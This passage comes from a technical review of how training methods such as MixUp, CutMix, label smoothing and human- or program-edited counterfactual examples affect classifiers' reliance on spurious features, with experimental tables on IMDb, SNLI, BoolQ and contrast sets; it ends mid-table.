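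Chidambaram and Ge prove the same theorem for label smoothing, so the result does not depend on blending images. Label smoothing leaves the images unchanged and replaces a fully certain label with, say, 95% positive and 5% negative, which also gives the output a fixed target. Selective mixing of images with the same label, which partly amounts to resampling the groups, keeps the labels certain, so this argument does not apply to it.

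### How much depends on weight decay

The two theorems differ in weight decay as well as in MixUp, and weight decay matters a great deal in the worked example because it heavily penalizes a background weight of 35. If we add weight decay with β = 0.001 to MixUp with uniform λ, the object weight rises to at least 0.119 times the background weight. Since the object is at least ten times as large as the background, this is enough to classify every image with a swapped background correctly. The MixUp theorem assumes no weight decay, and its conclusion need not hold when training uses both.

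The favourable result for standard training is also limited to core features that a linear classifier can use. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a two-layer network trained on data with a linear spurious feature and a quadratic core feature, which is harder to learn. The easier spurious feature provably delays the learning of the core feature. In the paper's experiments, the network also kept the spurious feature after it had learned the core one.

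For networks and other non-linear models, Chidambaram and Ge prove a weaker result. A model's MixUp loss exceeds the minimum by at least a constant times the variance of its vector of predicted probabilities over blends with the same labels and λ. Training must therefore reduce this variance to approach the minimum loss. The result does not determine which features a network will use to do so.

### Tests with added pixels and coloured backgrounds

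Chidambaram and Ge first tested the prediction by training classifiers to tell airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10 (10,000 training and 2,000 test images) and apples from aquarium fish in CIFAR-100 (1,000 training and 200 test images). In each training image, they set the red value of the top-left pixel to 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, on a scale where each colour channel has variance 1. They left the test images unchanged, so a classifier that had learned only this pixel would fail.

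They trained linear classifiers with 20 settings each of weight decay (β from 0 to 0.1), label smoothing (up to 0.75) and MixUp (α from 0 to 8), averaging over five runs. Test error was high at every setting of MixUp and label smoothing, and much lower at every non-zero setting of weight decay. The learned weights confirmed that MixUp and label smoothing had led the classifiers to rely on the altered pixel. The size of the altered value hardly mattered, even down to 0.00001.

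The second test used handwritten MNIST digits. Each of the ten digits had its own background colour in training, and these colours were swapped among the digits at test time. All the colours were very dark, with intensities of at most 16 out of 255. A network with one hidden layer of 2,048 units gave the same result as the linear classifiers. The dark colours were necessary for weight decay to succeed, because they made the digits easier to separate than the backgrounds, but they were not necessary for MixUp to fail.

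These experiments support the claim that MixUp does not protect against a constant spurious feature, but they are weaker evidence that MixUp does harm. The error was also high in the MixUp setting α = 0, which is standard training without weight decay, so much of the contrast seems to come from weight decay. Chidambaram and Ge note that their experiments are small and that their theory for networks does not cover the course of training.

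### Fewer examples to find the best boundary

Other theorems favour MixUp. Oh and Yun (2023), in *Provable Benefit of Mixup for Finding Optimal Decision Boundaries*, also study linear classifiers with the logistic loss. Their two classes are equally common and have Gaussian distributions with opposite centres and the same shape:

x ~ N(μ, Σ/κ) for positive examples,  x ~ N(−μ, Σ/κ) for negative ones.

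A larger κ means that the classes overlap less. If the test data have the same distribution, the most accurate classifier has weights in the direction Σ⁻¹μ. With unlimited data, both standard training and MixUp find this direction.

With limited data, standard training has more trouble finding the best decision boundary when the classes are further apart, because many boundaries then separate the training examples perfectly and few examples lie close enough to the best one to show where it is. Oh and Yun prove that the number of examples standard training needs grows exponentially with the separation κ, whereas a number proportional to κ² is enough for MixUp. Blending examples from opposite classes produces points in the gap between the classes, which help to locate the boundary. In simulations with 500 training examples, both methods found the best direction at κ = 0.5, but only MixUp came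 close at κ = 2.

This theorem and Chidambaram and Ge's both describe a preference for low-variance features. If the features are independent within each class, the direction Σ⁻¹μ weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, so a background that is nearly constant within each class gets a very large weight. This weighting is ideal as long as the relationship between the background and the label doesn't change.

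Suppose, for example, that the background averages ±0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the object averages ±2 with a standard deviation of 1. The ideal weights for the background and the object are then in the ratio 1,000 to 2, which gives almost 100% accuracy on the training distribution and almost 0% if the backgrounds are swapped. Standard training on few, well-separated examples stays closer to the direction μ, which gives about 98% in both cases. In this example, the classifier remains accurate when the backgrounds change because training did not find the best boundary for the training distribution.

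### Learning rare features

The second favourable result concerns core features that few training images contain. Zou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning*, give the example of a dataset with many brown cows and few black ones. In their mathematical model, each of the two classes has a common feature and a rare one. An image consists of patches, one of which contains the rare feature of the image's class with probability ρ and the common feature otherwise. Some other patches contain faint traces of either class's common feature, and the rest contain random noise.

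A two-layer network under standard training provably learns the common features first. It then fits the rare images by memorising their noise, which is faster than learning the rare feature. On new images with the rare feature, the memorised noise doesn't help, and faint traces of the common features mislead the network about half the time. The total error is therefore at least ρ/2.01, where ρ is the fraction of images with the rare feature.

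Some MixUp blends place a common feature v and a rare feature v′ in the same patch, as λv + (1 − λ)v′. A unit that is learning to respond to v then also moves towards v′. With a fixed λ between 0.5 and 1, the test error provably falls to nearly zero at some point in training.

These results are consistent with the minimum-variance theorem. As Chidambaram and Ge point out, both the common and the rare feature in this model are fixed patterns, and the high-variance part of the image is noise. A preference for low variance therefore favours the core features. On Waterbirds-like data with varied birds and uniform backgrounds, the same preference would favour the background, which is the spurious feature. The model of Zou and colleagues contains no spurious feature that dominates a class, so their theorem does not cover such data.

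The two analyses also concern different stages of training. Chidambaram and Ge describe the minimiser of the loss, whereas Zou and colleagues find that MixUp helps with rare features mostly early on, which led them to switch it off partway through. On CIFAR-10, without other augmentation or weight decay, a ResNet-18 did better when they stopped MixUp after 125 of 200 rounds than when they used it throughout. Stopping MixUp early might also limit the preference for constant backgrounds, but neither paper tests this.

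Zou and colleagues also question the usual explanation of MixUp, that it makes a network's output change linearly between examples. They still obtained large gains on CIFAR-10 when they blended images and labels with different weights, 0.7 for the images and 0.8 for the labels.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization*, consider classes with two features that are each sufficient for recognition, such as the nose and tail of an aircraft. They prove that a three-layer network under standard training learns only one of the two well, and so misclassifies images that lack it. Augmentations that sometimes remove a feature, such as random cropping, make the network learn both. In their analysis, MixUp makes the network robust to noise, and CutMix provides both benefits. Both features in their setup truly identify the class. If one were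 instead a background that only correlated with the label, a network that learned both would still use the background alongside the object.

### CutMix and equal contributions

In the Gaussian model of Oh and Yun, methods like CutMix, which take some features from one example and the rest from another, need even fewer examples than MixUp, and the number no longer grows with κ. But they generally converge to the wrong classifier. When the classes are far apart, this classifier depends only on the centre μ and ignores how much each feature varies.

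If the mask picks each feature independently with probability λ, then by symmetry every feature's average contribution to the classifier's output must be the same, so its weight is proportional to 1/μᵢ. A faint background then counts as much as a strong object feature, even if the background is not especially constant. Oh and Yun speculate that the distortion may be small in real images, or even helpful, for example if mixing makes some useful features appear together more often.

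Oh and Yun (2024), in *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning*, found a similar equality in a simple network. Each image in their model has at least eight patches. One contains a class feature, which may be common, rare or extremely rare, and the others contain noise of different strengths. They compare standard training and CutMix with Cutout, which blanks out part of an image and keeps its label. All three methods fit the training images, but they learn different features:

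| Method | Features learned | Accuracy if 80% of images have common, 15% rare and 5% extremely rare features |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Common | 90% |
| Cutout | Common and rare | 97.5% |
| CutMix | All | Nearly 100% |

The accuracies follow from the theorems' formulas, since a network can only guess on images whose feature it has not learned. Oh and Yun used the same frequencies in a simulation with 300 images, and the networks trained with each method learned the features the theory predicts.

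Cutout helps because it sometimes hides the strong noise that the network would otherwise memorise. CutMix works by mixing labels in proportion to area, so a patch that fills one eighth of the image accounts for one eighth of the label. The loss is lowest when every patch of a training image contributes equally to the output, so the network must learn even the rarest features. But it also memorises the noise, which Oh and Yun warn could hurt performance on real images. The benefit for extremely rare features appears late in training, unlike the early benefit of MixUp, so stopping CutMix early could lose that benefit.

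The noise in this model is unrelated to the label. A background that predicted the label would count as a feature, and it would usually fill most of the patches. If it filled seven of eight patches and each patch contributed equally, it would account for seven eighths of the output. A swapped-in background would then contribute more to the output than the bird.

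## Experiments with text edited by people

Researchers have tested the predictions about label-flipping edits by training classifiers on text edited by people. Most of these experiments date from 2019 to 2022 and used BERT or its stronger successor RoBERTa. Both models are small and old by current standards, so their accuracies are mainly of historical interest, but the reasons the edits helped or failed probably matter for newer models too.

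### Reviews that people rewrote

In a 2019 study, Kaushik and colleagues hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, to edit IMDb film reviews. The researchers excluded the longest fifth of a collection of reviews and sampled 2,500 of the rest, half of them positive. Two workers edited each review, with instructions to make the opposite label apply, keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. Workers earned $0.65 per edit, which took about five minutes. The researchers rejected about 2% of the revisions and kept one per review, picked at random. That left 1,707 reviews for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing, each paired with its revision.

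One editor changed a reviewer's description of the world of Atlantis from "fantastic" to "supposed to be fantastic". Another changed a "thoroughly captivating thriller-drama" to a "thoroughly mind numbing" one and put the genre in scare quotes. Two editors given the same review seldom made the same changes. The places they edited overlapped by 25.5% on average, and by only 16.2% in the longest reviews, where there are many ways to reverse the verdict and each editor uses only some of them.

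The table shows percentage accuracy on original and revised test reviews. The Bi-LSTM is a small network that processes text in both directions and was not pre-trained here.

| Training reviews | Bi-LSTM, original | Bi-LSTM, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 79.3 | 55.7 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,707 revised | 62.5 | 89.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both together (3,414) | 81.5 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
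| 3,400 original | 80.4 | 59.6 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 19,000 original | 86.3 | 68.0 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| 19,000 original and 1,707 revised | 88.7 | 79.5 | 93.2 | 93.9 |

The Bi-LSTM trained only on original reviews did little better than guessing on the revised ones. BERT lost only five points, perhaps because its pre-training had covered text in which the spurious patterns did not hold. Training on both versions fixed most of the problem for both models, but it doubled the amount of data. BERT scored 1.7 points lower on original reviews and 9 points higher on revised ones when trained on the combined set than when trained on 3,400 original reviews.

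The revised test reviews came from the same pool of workers as the revised training reviews. A classifier could do well on them partly by learning how those workers edit, so text from other sources is a better test. The next table compares training on 3,400 original reviews (first figure) with training on the combined set of the same size (second figure). Naive Bayes is a classifier that adds up the evidence from each word separately, and ELMo is a pre-trained language model from before BERT.

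| Classifier | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 74.7 → 77.1 | 61.2 → 66.5 | 81.8 → 87.6 |
| Naive Bayes | 66.9 → 82.6 | 64.6 → 73.9 | 77.5 → 89.6 |
| ELMo | 79.1 → 78.4 | 69.5 → 70.0 | 82.0 → 87.2 |
| Bi-LSTM | 65.9 → 82.7 | 55.3 → 68.7 | 78.0 → 86.2 |
| BERT | 80.0 → 85.1 | 79.3 → 82.9 | 85.3 → 89.4 |

The edits helped in 14 of the 15 comparisons. This is the strongest evidence for human edits in the fine-tuning literature, because the comparisons use equal amounts of data and test texts from other sources. The gains are largest for the classifiers that do worst without edits.

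### Why untouched words stop predicting the label

Linear classifiers trained on the original reviews gave a lot of weight to words such as "romantic", "will" and "my" for positive reviews, and "horror", "script" and "minutes" for negative ones. Editors left these words alone because they don't express an opinion. Each word therefore appears in both versions of a review, once with each label, and doesn't help predict the label when the original and edited reviews are combined.

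The same argument applies to combinations of words and features that nobody has thought of. Any rule that uses only the text that the edits left unchanged must give both versions of a review the same answer, and that answer is right for exactly one of them. Such a rule therefore scores 50% on the pairs, however complex it is.

To test how much classifiers could learn from the unedited text, Kaushik and colleagues deleted the edited passages from the original training reviews. The remaining text was compatible with either verdict, yet the SVM still reached 57.8% accuracy on full test reviews and the Bi-LSTM 60.2%. BERT got 49.2%, which is no better than guessing. The simpler classifiers may have relied partly on weak but legitimate evidence, which the edits cancel along with the spurious correlations.

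The word counts cancel only if nearly every review is paired with a revision. Suppose 70% of the original reviews that contain a certain word are positive. Adding 1,707 revisions to 19,000 originals lowers that share only to about 67%. Naive Bayes depends entirely on such counts, and its accuracy on revised reviews rose only from 42.8% to 48.4% with these additions, but it reached 91.2% with the fully paired set. BERT improved from 88.3% to 93.9% with the same 1,707 revisions, so it must have gained something other than balanced word counts. It may have learned to give more weight to the words that editors change, or to recognize the editors' style.

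A classifier that could recognise revised reviews by their style could get around the cancellation by associating "horror" with negative verdicts in originals and with positive ones in revisions. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell the two kinds apart, and it was right 77.3% of the time, well above chance. BERT could therefore have used style in this way, although the results on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp suggest that it did not depend on it.

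### Sentence pairs

The same study applied the method to language inference, using pairs from SNLI, a dataset in which crowd workers were given a description of a scene (the premise) and wrote a second sentence to go with it (the hypothesis). Workers edited either the hypothesis or the premise so that the pair fit each of the two other labels. For example, one premise described students in a lecture hall, and an editor changed the hypothesis from "Students are indoors", which follows from the premise, to "Students are on the soccer field", which contradicts it. Other workers checked the labels, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. Each of the roughly 1,670 original training pairs ended up with four revisions, for a total of about 8,300 pairs including the originals.

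| Training pairs for BERT | SNLI | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| 8,300 original | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 8,300 original and revised | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 500,000 original | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

With training sets of equal size, including edited pairs lowered scores by 4.3 points on ordinary SNLI pairs and raised them by 20 points on revised premises. Even training on 500,000 original pairs gave lower scores on revised premises than training on 8,300 pairs that included edits.

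Models can often predict an SNLI label from the hypothesis alone, a well-known flaw in the dataset, and revised premises are hard for models that rely on it. A Bi-LSTM that saw only hypotheses reached 69.0% accuracy on SNLI after training on 500,000 pairs, compared with 34.7% for always choosing the most common label. It reached 60.2% after training on 8,300 original pairs, but only 44.0% with the edited set of the same size. In the edited set, three of the five versions of each pair share a hypothesis but have different labels, so a model that sees only the hypothesis can label at most one of the three correctly.

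Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, explain why more data of the usual kind does not remove such flaws. They imagine someone collecting data who sees a word equally often with positive and negative labels but discards each negative case with probability r. The word then has a positive label in a fraction 1/(2 − r) of the remaining cases, which is two thirds at r = 0.5, no matter how much data the person collects. A larger dataset only makes the bias easier to detect. They tested the 28,000 words in SNLI and found that a very large number were linked to a label more strongly than chance would allow, including ordinary words such as "for" and "to".

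They also argue that in language understanding no single word should predict the label, not even "amazing" in a film review. This is a stricter standard than the causal one. They accept that "amazing" is useful for classifying reviews, and object only to treating that usefulness as evidence that a machine understands them.

Every test pair in the inference experiments came from SNLI or from edits of SNLI, so the results did not show whether edits help on sentence pairs from another source.

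### Comparisons at equal size and equal cost

In *More Bang for Your Buck*, Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020) asked whether editing examples is a good way to spend a fixed budget. They used BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. Workers changed up to four words of a question to reverse its answer, and kept editing until RoBERTa gave a low-confidence answer to the new question. Other workers then checked the answers. This expanded about 4,000 questions into a set of 17,000, in clusters of closely related questions.

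Let r now be the price of an edited question relative to a new one. A cluster of c questions costs as much as 1 + (c − 1)r new questions, because someone has to write the first question from scratch. With clusters of four and r = 1/3, a budget for 1,500 new questions pays for 750 clusters, or 3,000 questions. The same budget pays for about 2,140 questions at r = 0.6 and 1,500 at r = 1.

Khashabi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on such sets and found that clusters gave better results when r was 0.6 or less. At r = 1/3, the advantage was about 10% on edited questions written by experts and 5% on MultiRC, a set of questions from other domains. When edits cost as much as new questions, cluster size made no difference on two of the three test sets, so the benefit came mostly from being able to afford more questions.

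Whether editing questions is worthwhile then depends on the price. Each edit cost $0.20, but the researchers did not know what an original BoolQ question had cost and assumed $0.60. Joshi and He cite later work on collecting inference data, which found that edited and new examples cost about the same. At equal prices, editing questions is worthwhile only when it is impossible to get more original examples, as with a rare language or a small set of real user queries.

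They also report results for the full datasets, which happen to be nearly equal in size (about 9,400 original training questions and 9,700 in the edited set):

| Training questions | BoolQ | Expert edits of BoolQ | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.1% | 71.1% | 70.3% |
| Edited set | 78.6% | 69.3% | 76.5% |
| Both | 85.5% | 76.4% | 78.8% |

Training on the edited set gave better results on MultiRC but clearly worse results on ordinary BoolQ questions, and it gave no advantage on the experts' edits. The MultiRC test has only 260 questions, so the gain amounts to 16 questions. Training on both sets gave the best results on the two unfamiliar tests, but it used twice as much data.

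In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) ran the missing test for language inference, on data from another source. They trained RoBERTa-base on the 8,300 pairs from Kaushik and colleagues, on five random samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 original pairs that the editors started from. They ran each kind of training 20 times with different settings and compared median accuracy on MNLI.

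The edited set beat the 1,700 originals but did no better than the same number of ordinary pairs. Results were similar on most of a set of specialised diagnostic tests. The exception was a test that adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which doesn't change the correct label. On that test, the edited set did worse than the ordinary pairs and even the 1,700 originals, so adding the 6,600 edited pairs hurt performance.

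Huang and colleagues suggest an explanation for the lack of a general gain by counting the distinct sequences of words in each training set:

| Sequence | Ordinary pairs (8,300) | Edited set (8,300) | Originals only (1,700) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 6,200 | 4,800 | 3,500 |
| Two words | 30,400 | 21,600 | 13,000 |
| Three words | 52,300 | 36,300 | 19,900 |
| Four words | 60,200 | 42,500 | 21,500 |

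The edited set has about 70% as much variety in sequences of two or more words as the ordinary set. A minimal edit repeats most of the original text, which cancels the spurious features but adds little new language. With a fixed number of examples, there is a tradeoff between cancelling spurious features and varying the language.

### What happens when edits are all alike

Joshi and He tested whether the edits were also too limited in type. To see whether incomplete edits do harm in real text, as they do in the linear model, they used linguistic rules to sort the SNLI edits into six types. The most common were word swaps ("swimming" to "running"), insertions ("the man" to "the tall man") and replacements of short phrases. Changes of quantity, deletions and negations were rarer.

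They then trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of a single type, and tested it on edits of every type. The baseline used 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. The table gives the average accuracy over five runs, in per cent.

| Training data | Word swaps | Insertions | Phrases | Quantities | Negations | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
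| Word swaps | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on word swaps improved accuracy on word swaps but lowered it on all five other types. Training on insertions lowered accuracy on negations by 14 points. The results vary by several points between runs, so the smaller gaps are uncertain, but the pattern matches the linear model's prediction. Training on phrase replacements transferred better, probably because this broad category includes changes similar to the other types.

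The damage was smaller on BoolQ. Edited questions alone were not enough to train a classifier, so Joshi and He trained on 9,427 questions, 683 of them edited. Including word swaps raised accuracy on every type of edit, for example from 61.0% to 70.8% on quantity edits. Including negations lowered accuracy by two or three points on word swaps and phrase edits. The model could presumably still learn the core features that the editors had missed, because 93% of the training set was unedited.

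They also trained on all types of SNLI edits together, varied the size of the training set, and tested on MNLI. The edited data was more useful than ordinary pairs only below about 2,000 examples. Above that, adding ordinary pairs kept improving results, while the benefit of adding edits levelled off. On BoolQ, edited and ordinary questions were about equally useful at 1,000 examples, and adding more edited questions made results on MultiRC worse. This is hard to reconcile with the MultiRC gain that Khashabi and colleagues report. The two papers use different measures (F1 and accuracy) and different training sets, and the test is so small that neither result is reliable.

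Better pre-training also reduced the benefit. On MNLI, BERT scored 60.2% with edited data and 59.7% with ordinary pairs, a difference well within the variation between runs. RoBERTa scored 70.0% with edited data and 73.8% with ordinary pairs. Joshi and He suggest that a stronger model can already learn from the few ordinary examples that go against a spurious pattern, so the edits help less.

Uniform editing can also create a new spurious correlation. Editors can easily turn a pair into a contradiction by inserting "not" or "no". Negation was already correlated with contradiction in SNLI, and the edits strengthened the correlation. On the test that adds "and false is not true", RoBERTa scored 49.6% after training on edited data and 57.5% after training on ordinary pairs. On real MNLI pairs where the hypothesis contains a negation but is not a contradiction, it scored 55.7% and 63.3%, respectively.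 The spread between runs is about four points in some of these conditions, but Huang and colleagues had independently found the same weakness.

Among pairs with high word overlap, entailment was also more common in the edited data than in the original data, which strengthens another known shortcut, predicting entailment from word overlap. The test could not show whether this hurt the models, because those trained on either kind of data scored below 10% on the HANS pairs where the shortcut fails.

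### Is the fault in the edits or in the idea?

These failures may occur because workers all edit in the same few ways, and more varied edits might succeed. Joshi and He tested this by keeping the training set at 1,400 examples and adding edit types one at a time, from insertions alone to all six types. Accuracy on MNLI rose as they added types, and with all six it was higher than with ordinary pairs.

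This supports the reply, since the number of examples stayed the same and only their variety changed. But the types were added in only one order, so some of the rise may come from particular types, such as phrase replacements, rather than from the number of types. The advantage also disappeared in larger sets that contained all six types. Workers kept producing the same kinds of edits, so later edits added little.

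Even if editors covered every core feature, minimal edits would still repeat most of their source, so more varied edits would not solve the problem that Huang and colleagues identified by counting words. This drawback of minimal edits matters most when new examples are easy to get.

Neither objection explains why edited film reviews helped on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp at equal size while edited sentence pairs did not help on MNLI. Text length may be the reason. Reversing a review usually means changing several passages, so the edits may cover much of what makes it positive or negative. In a one-line hypothesis, an editor can flip the label with one word and leave every other core feature unchanged. This explanation would fit the linear model, but none of these experiments tests it.

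### Newer models

*PairCFR*, a 2024 paper that adds a training term for comparing each example with its edited partner, still describes the out-of-domain results of edited training data as inconsistent. It cites Huang and colleagues and Joshi and He among the evidence.

Edited texts can also be used without any training, by putting a few in a large language model's prompt. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Comparable Demonstrations are Important in In-Context Learning*, gave GPT-3.5-turbo 4, 8 or 12 worked examples from the collections of Kaushik and colleagues. They compared prompts that paired original texts with their edited versions against prompts with the same number of randomly chosen examples. With 12 examples, the edited pairs raised accuracy from 85.4% to 90.8% on Amazon reviews and from 91.0% to 94.4% on Yelp, and left it almost unchanged on IMDb. On the two halves of MNLI,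 the gains were about two points.

Fan and colleagues tested only 500 texts from each source, so gains of two or three points could be due to chance. Still, the results resemble those from fine-tuning, with more benefit for reviews than for sentence pairs. The researchers also asked the model to work out the task from four examples. When the examples were chosen in other ways, the model sometimes picked up on an incidental feature of the texts and described the task as judging reviews of comedy. Edited pairs led to better descriptions. The cost of editing hardly matters here, because a dozen edits are enough.

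In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three commercial language models on 10,000 SNLI pairs and compared them with RoBERTa and its successor DeBERTa, which were trained on the full set of about 550,000. GPT-4o-mini scored 86.9% on one half of MNLI, a little above RoBERTa-large. It averaged 59.6% on a group of harder inference tests, compared with 42.6% for RoBERTa-large. They conclude that the older models are no longer suitable baselines for research on robustness. This criticism applies to nearly all the experiments on edited training data.

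Stacey and colleagues' results show that narrow training data can still make a capable model worse on other tests. Fine-tuning on SNLI raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on SNLI itself from 85.0% to 92.5%, but lowered its average on the harder tests from 64.8% to 59.6%. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the average on those tests fell from 76.9% to 65.9%. Stacey and colleagues did not try human edits as a remedy, and no published study seems to have fine-tuned a recent large model on human edits and on an equal number of ordinary examples. It is therefore unknown whether the negative results for RoBERTa carry over to current models.

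### Contrast sets

Edited examples are better established in testing than in training. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed that the people who build a dataset should also edit some of its test examples in small ways that usually change the correct answer. A test example and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model is consistent on the set if it gets every example in it right. On pairs of reviews with opposite labels, a classifier that uses only the words left unchanged by the edits would have 50% accuracy but zero consistency.

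They built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested models that were among the best at the time. The table gives four of the results, measured by accuracy for IMDb and BoolQ, F1 for DROP (a reading test that involves arithmetic), and correct attachments for the grammar task.

| Dataset | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
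| DROP | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Grammar (attachment of phrases) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

In the grammar task, a program has to decide which word a phrase belongs to. In "demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" goes with "talks", but in "demanded talks with great urgency", "with great urgency" goes with "demanded". The program nearly always attached both phrases to the same word, although it scored 95.7% on a standard grammar benchmark. Ordinary test data would rarely reveal this, because it seldom contains the same three words, such as "demanded talks with", in both meanings.

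Difficulty alone does not explain the models' lower scores on the edited examples. On IMDb, people scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edits. Across the four datasets with human scores, people's largest drop was 6.8 points, on a test of which person or thing a phrase refers to. The model dropped 15.1 points on that test.

Contrast sets can be useful for testing even when similar edits make poor training data. A model trained on a set that covers only some core features may learn to ignore the rest, whereas a test with the same gap will miss some faults but still find real ones. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a low score shows that a model has not mastered the task, but a high score does not show that it has. Tests also need far fewer examples than training. For most of the datasets, experts took one to three minutes per edit, so 1,000 examples took between 17 and 50 hours.

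Two of their rules help keep the tests informative. Experts choose beforehand which abilities the edits should test, which guards against crowd workers' habits. Models also do not train on edits of the same kind, because they could learn the editors' habits and pass without the ability being tested. By that standard, the high scores on revised IMDb reviews are weak evidence, because the models were also trained on revised IMDb reviews.

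Later evaluations adopted the method. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) uses the contrast sets for BoolQ and IMDb in a broad comparison of language models, and *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) includes both in a set of tests based on the EU's AI Act. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) uses human-annotated counterfactuals to test classifiers trained on machine-written ones.

In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 19 models with up to 13 billion parameters on ordinary data to measure how far newer models had closed the gap. The best score on the edited IMDb examples was 95.7%, slightly above the 93.9% that people scored in the earlier study, so that test no longer distinguishes between good models. The best scores were 79.3% on the BoolQ contrast set and 82.9% on the SNLI pairs from Kaushik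 and colleagues, each nine or ten points below the same model's score on ordinary test data.

Part of the remaining gap on SNLI came from the training data. Gupta and colleagues also trained an 11-billion-parameter model on WANLI, a newer collection of inference pairs that people and a language model wrote together. These examples were better than SNLI's, and the model trained on them without counterfactual partners. Its accuracy was only 78.3% on ordinary WANLI pairs, but did not drop on the edited SNLI pairs.

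## Experiments with text edited by rules and language models

Programs can edit far more text than people can, with little human effort, but they may change more than they should or give the edited text the wrong label. An improvement may also come simply from the extra text, in which case ordinary generated examples would work just as well.

### Swapping words

Gender swapping is an attribute edit in which a program replaces each gendered word with its partner from a list. Lu and colleagues used it to counter gender bias in 2018, and Zmigrod and colleagues adapted it in 2019 to languages in which other words must also change their endings.

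*COBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) made the swap one step of a larger method. One edit changed a woman talking on a cellphone in front of blue railings to a man doing the same. The researchers further pre-trained BERT on IMDb film reviews and measured how strongly it preferred stereotyped sentences to their counterparts, on a scale where 50 means no preference. BERT scored 58.6 and 59.7 on two tests after training on the original reviews alone, and 51.4 and 52.0 when edited versions were added. The edited versions also differed from the originals in other ways, so the swap may account for only part of the improvement.

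The gender swap did not help BERT classify film reviews. BERT scored 94.9% on IMDb when trained on reviews that GPT-4o-mini had reworded without changing their content, and adding the gender swap lowered this to 92.9%. Gender is probably not an important shortcut in film reviews, which would explain why the swap did not help, but not why it lowered the score.

Antonym substitution is a label-flipping edit. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, first train a simple word-counting classifier and list the words with the largest weights. To find the core features among them, they look for pairs of sentences with opposite labels that are nearly identical apart from one word, such as "This was an amazing book" and "This was a boring book". Human annotators agreed with 27 of the 32 words that this procedure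 selected on IMDb.

The program then replaces every selected word with an antonym from a dictionary and flips the label. "This was a free book that sounded boring to me" becomes a positive review with "interesting" in place of "boring". In the original data, "free" predicted negative reviews, with a weight of −1.41. Adding the edited reviews to the training data weakened this to −0.92.

The table shows percentage accuracy on original IMDb reviews and on the versions that Kaushik and colleagues' workers revised. For the last two columns, Wang and Culotta cut each augmented training set to the size of the original.

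| Training reviews | Original | Revised | Original, equal size | Revised, equal size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 81.6 | 61.5 | 81.6 | 61.5 |
| With antonyms, words found automatically | 74.2 | 74.4 | 64.8 | 71.3 |
| With antonyms, 282 words chosen by people | 77.3 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 78.7 |
| With human edits | 81.8 | 86.9 | 80.7 | 84.8 |

A classifier trained on reviews edited with a list of 282 words did nearly as well on revised reviews as one trained on 1,707 human edits. But the word-list edits made the classifier worse on ordinary reviews. With training set size held constant, the loss was 11.5 points, compared with 0.9 for human edits. Wang and Culotta call the effect of controlling for size minor, with changes of less than four points, but their figures include drops of up to 9.4 points.

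Joshi and He's linear model suggests a reason. A long review expresses sentiment in many ways, and edits based on a word list change only some of them, so the classifier learns to ignore the rest.

### Borrowing phrases from real text

Most methods based on language models choose a feature to change, have the model write an edited version, discard versions with the wrong label, and train a classifier on the rest together with the originals. Unless steered toward other edits, a language model tends to pick the easiest one, as people do. For example, when GPT-3 had to edit "My taxes are $135" to contradict a speaker who gave that figure, it wrote "My taxes are not $135". Edits like this strengthen the existing link between negation and contradiction.

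*CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) adds a search step to make the edits more varied. It trains a retriever to find real sentences that resemble an example but have the opposite label. For the tax example, the retriever returned a sentence about a sister who had spent over $2,000 on a computer she would probably never use. Given words from that sentence to use in its edit, GPT-3 wrote "My taxes are probably over $135".

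For sentiment, Dixit and colleagues edited the same IMDb reviews that Kaushik and colleagues' workers had edited. There were about 1,700 of them, or about 7% of the training set. The table shows classifiers' accuracy on short film-review sentences (SST-2), tweets, Yelp reviews and human-edited IMDb reviews.

| Added to the IMDb training set | SST-2 | Tweets | Yelp | Edited IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
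| Nothing | 84.6 | 75.3 | 90.0 | 83.8 |
| Ordinary augmentation | 73.2 | 69.7 | 84.5 | 84.4 |
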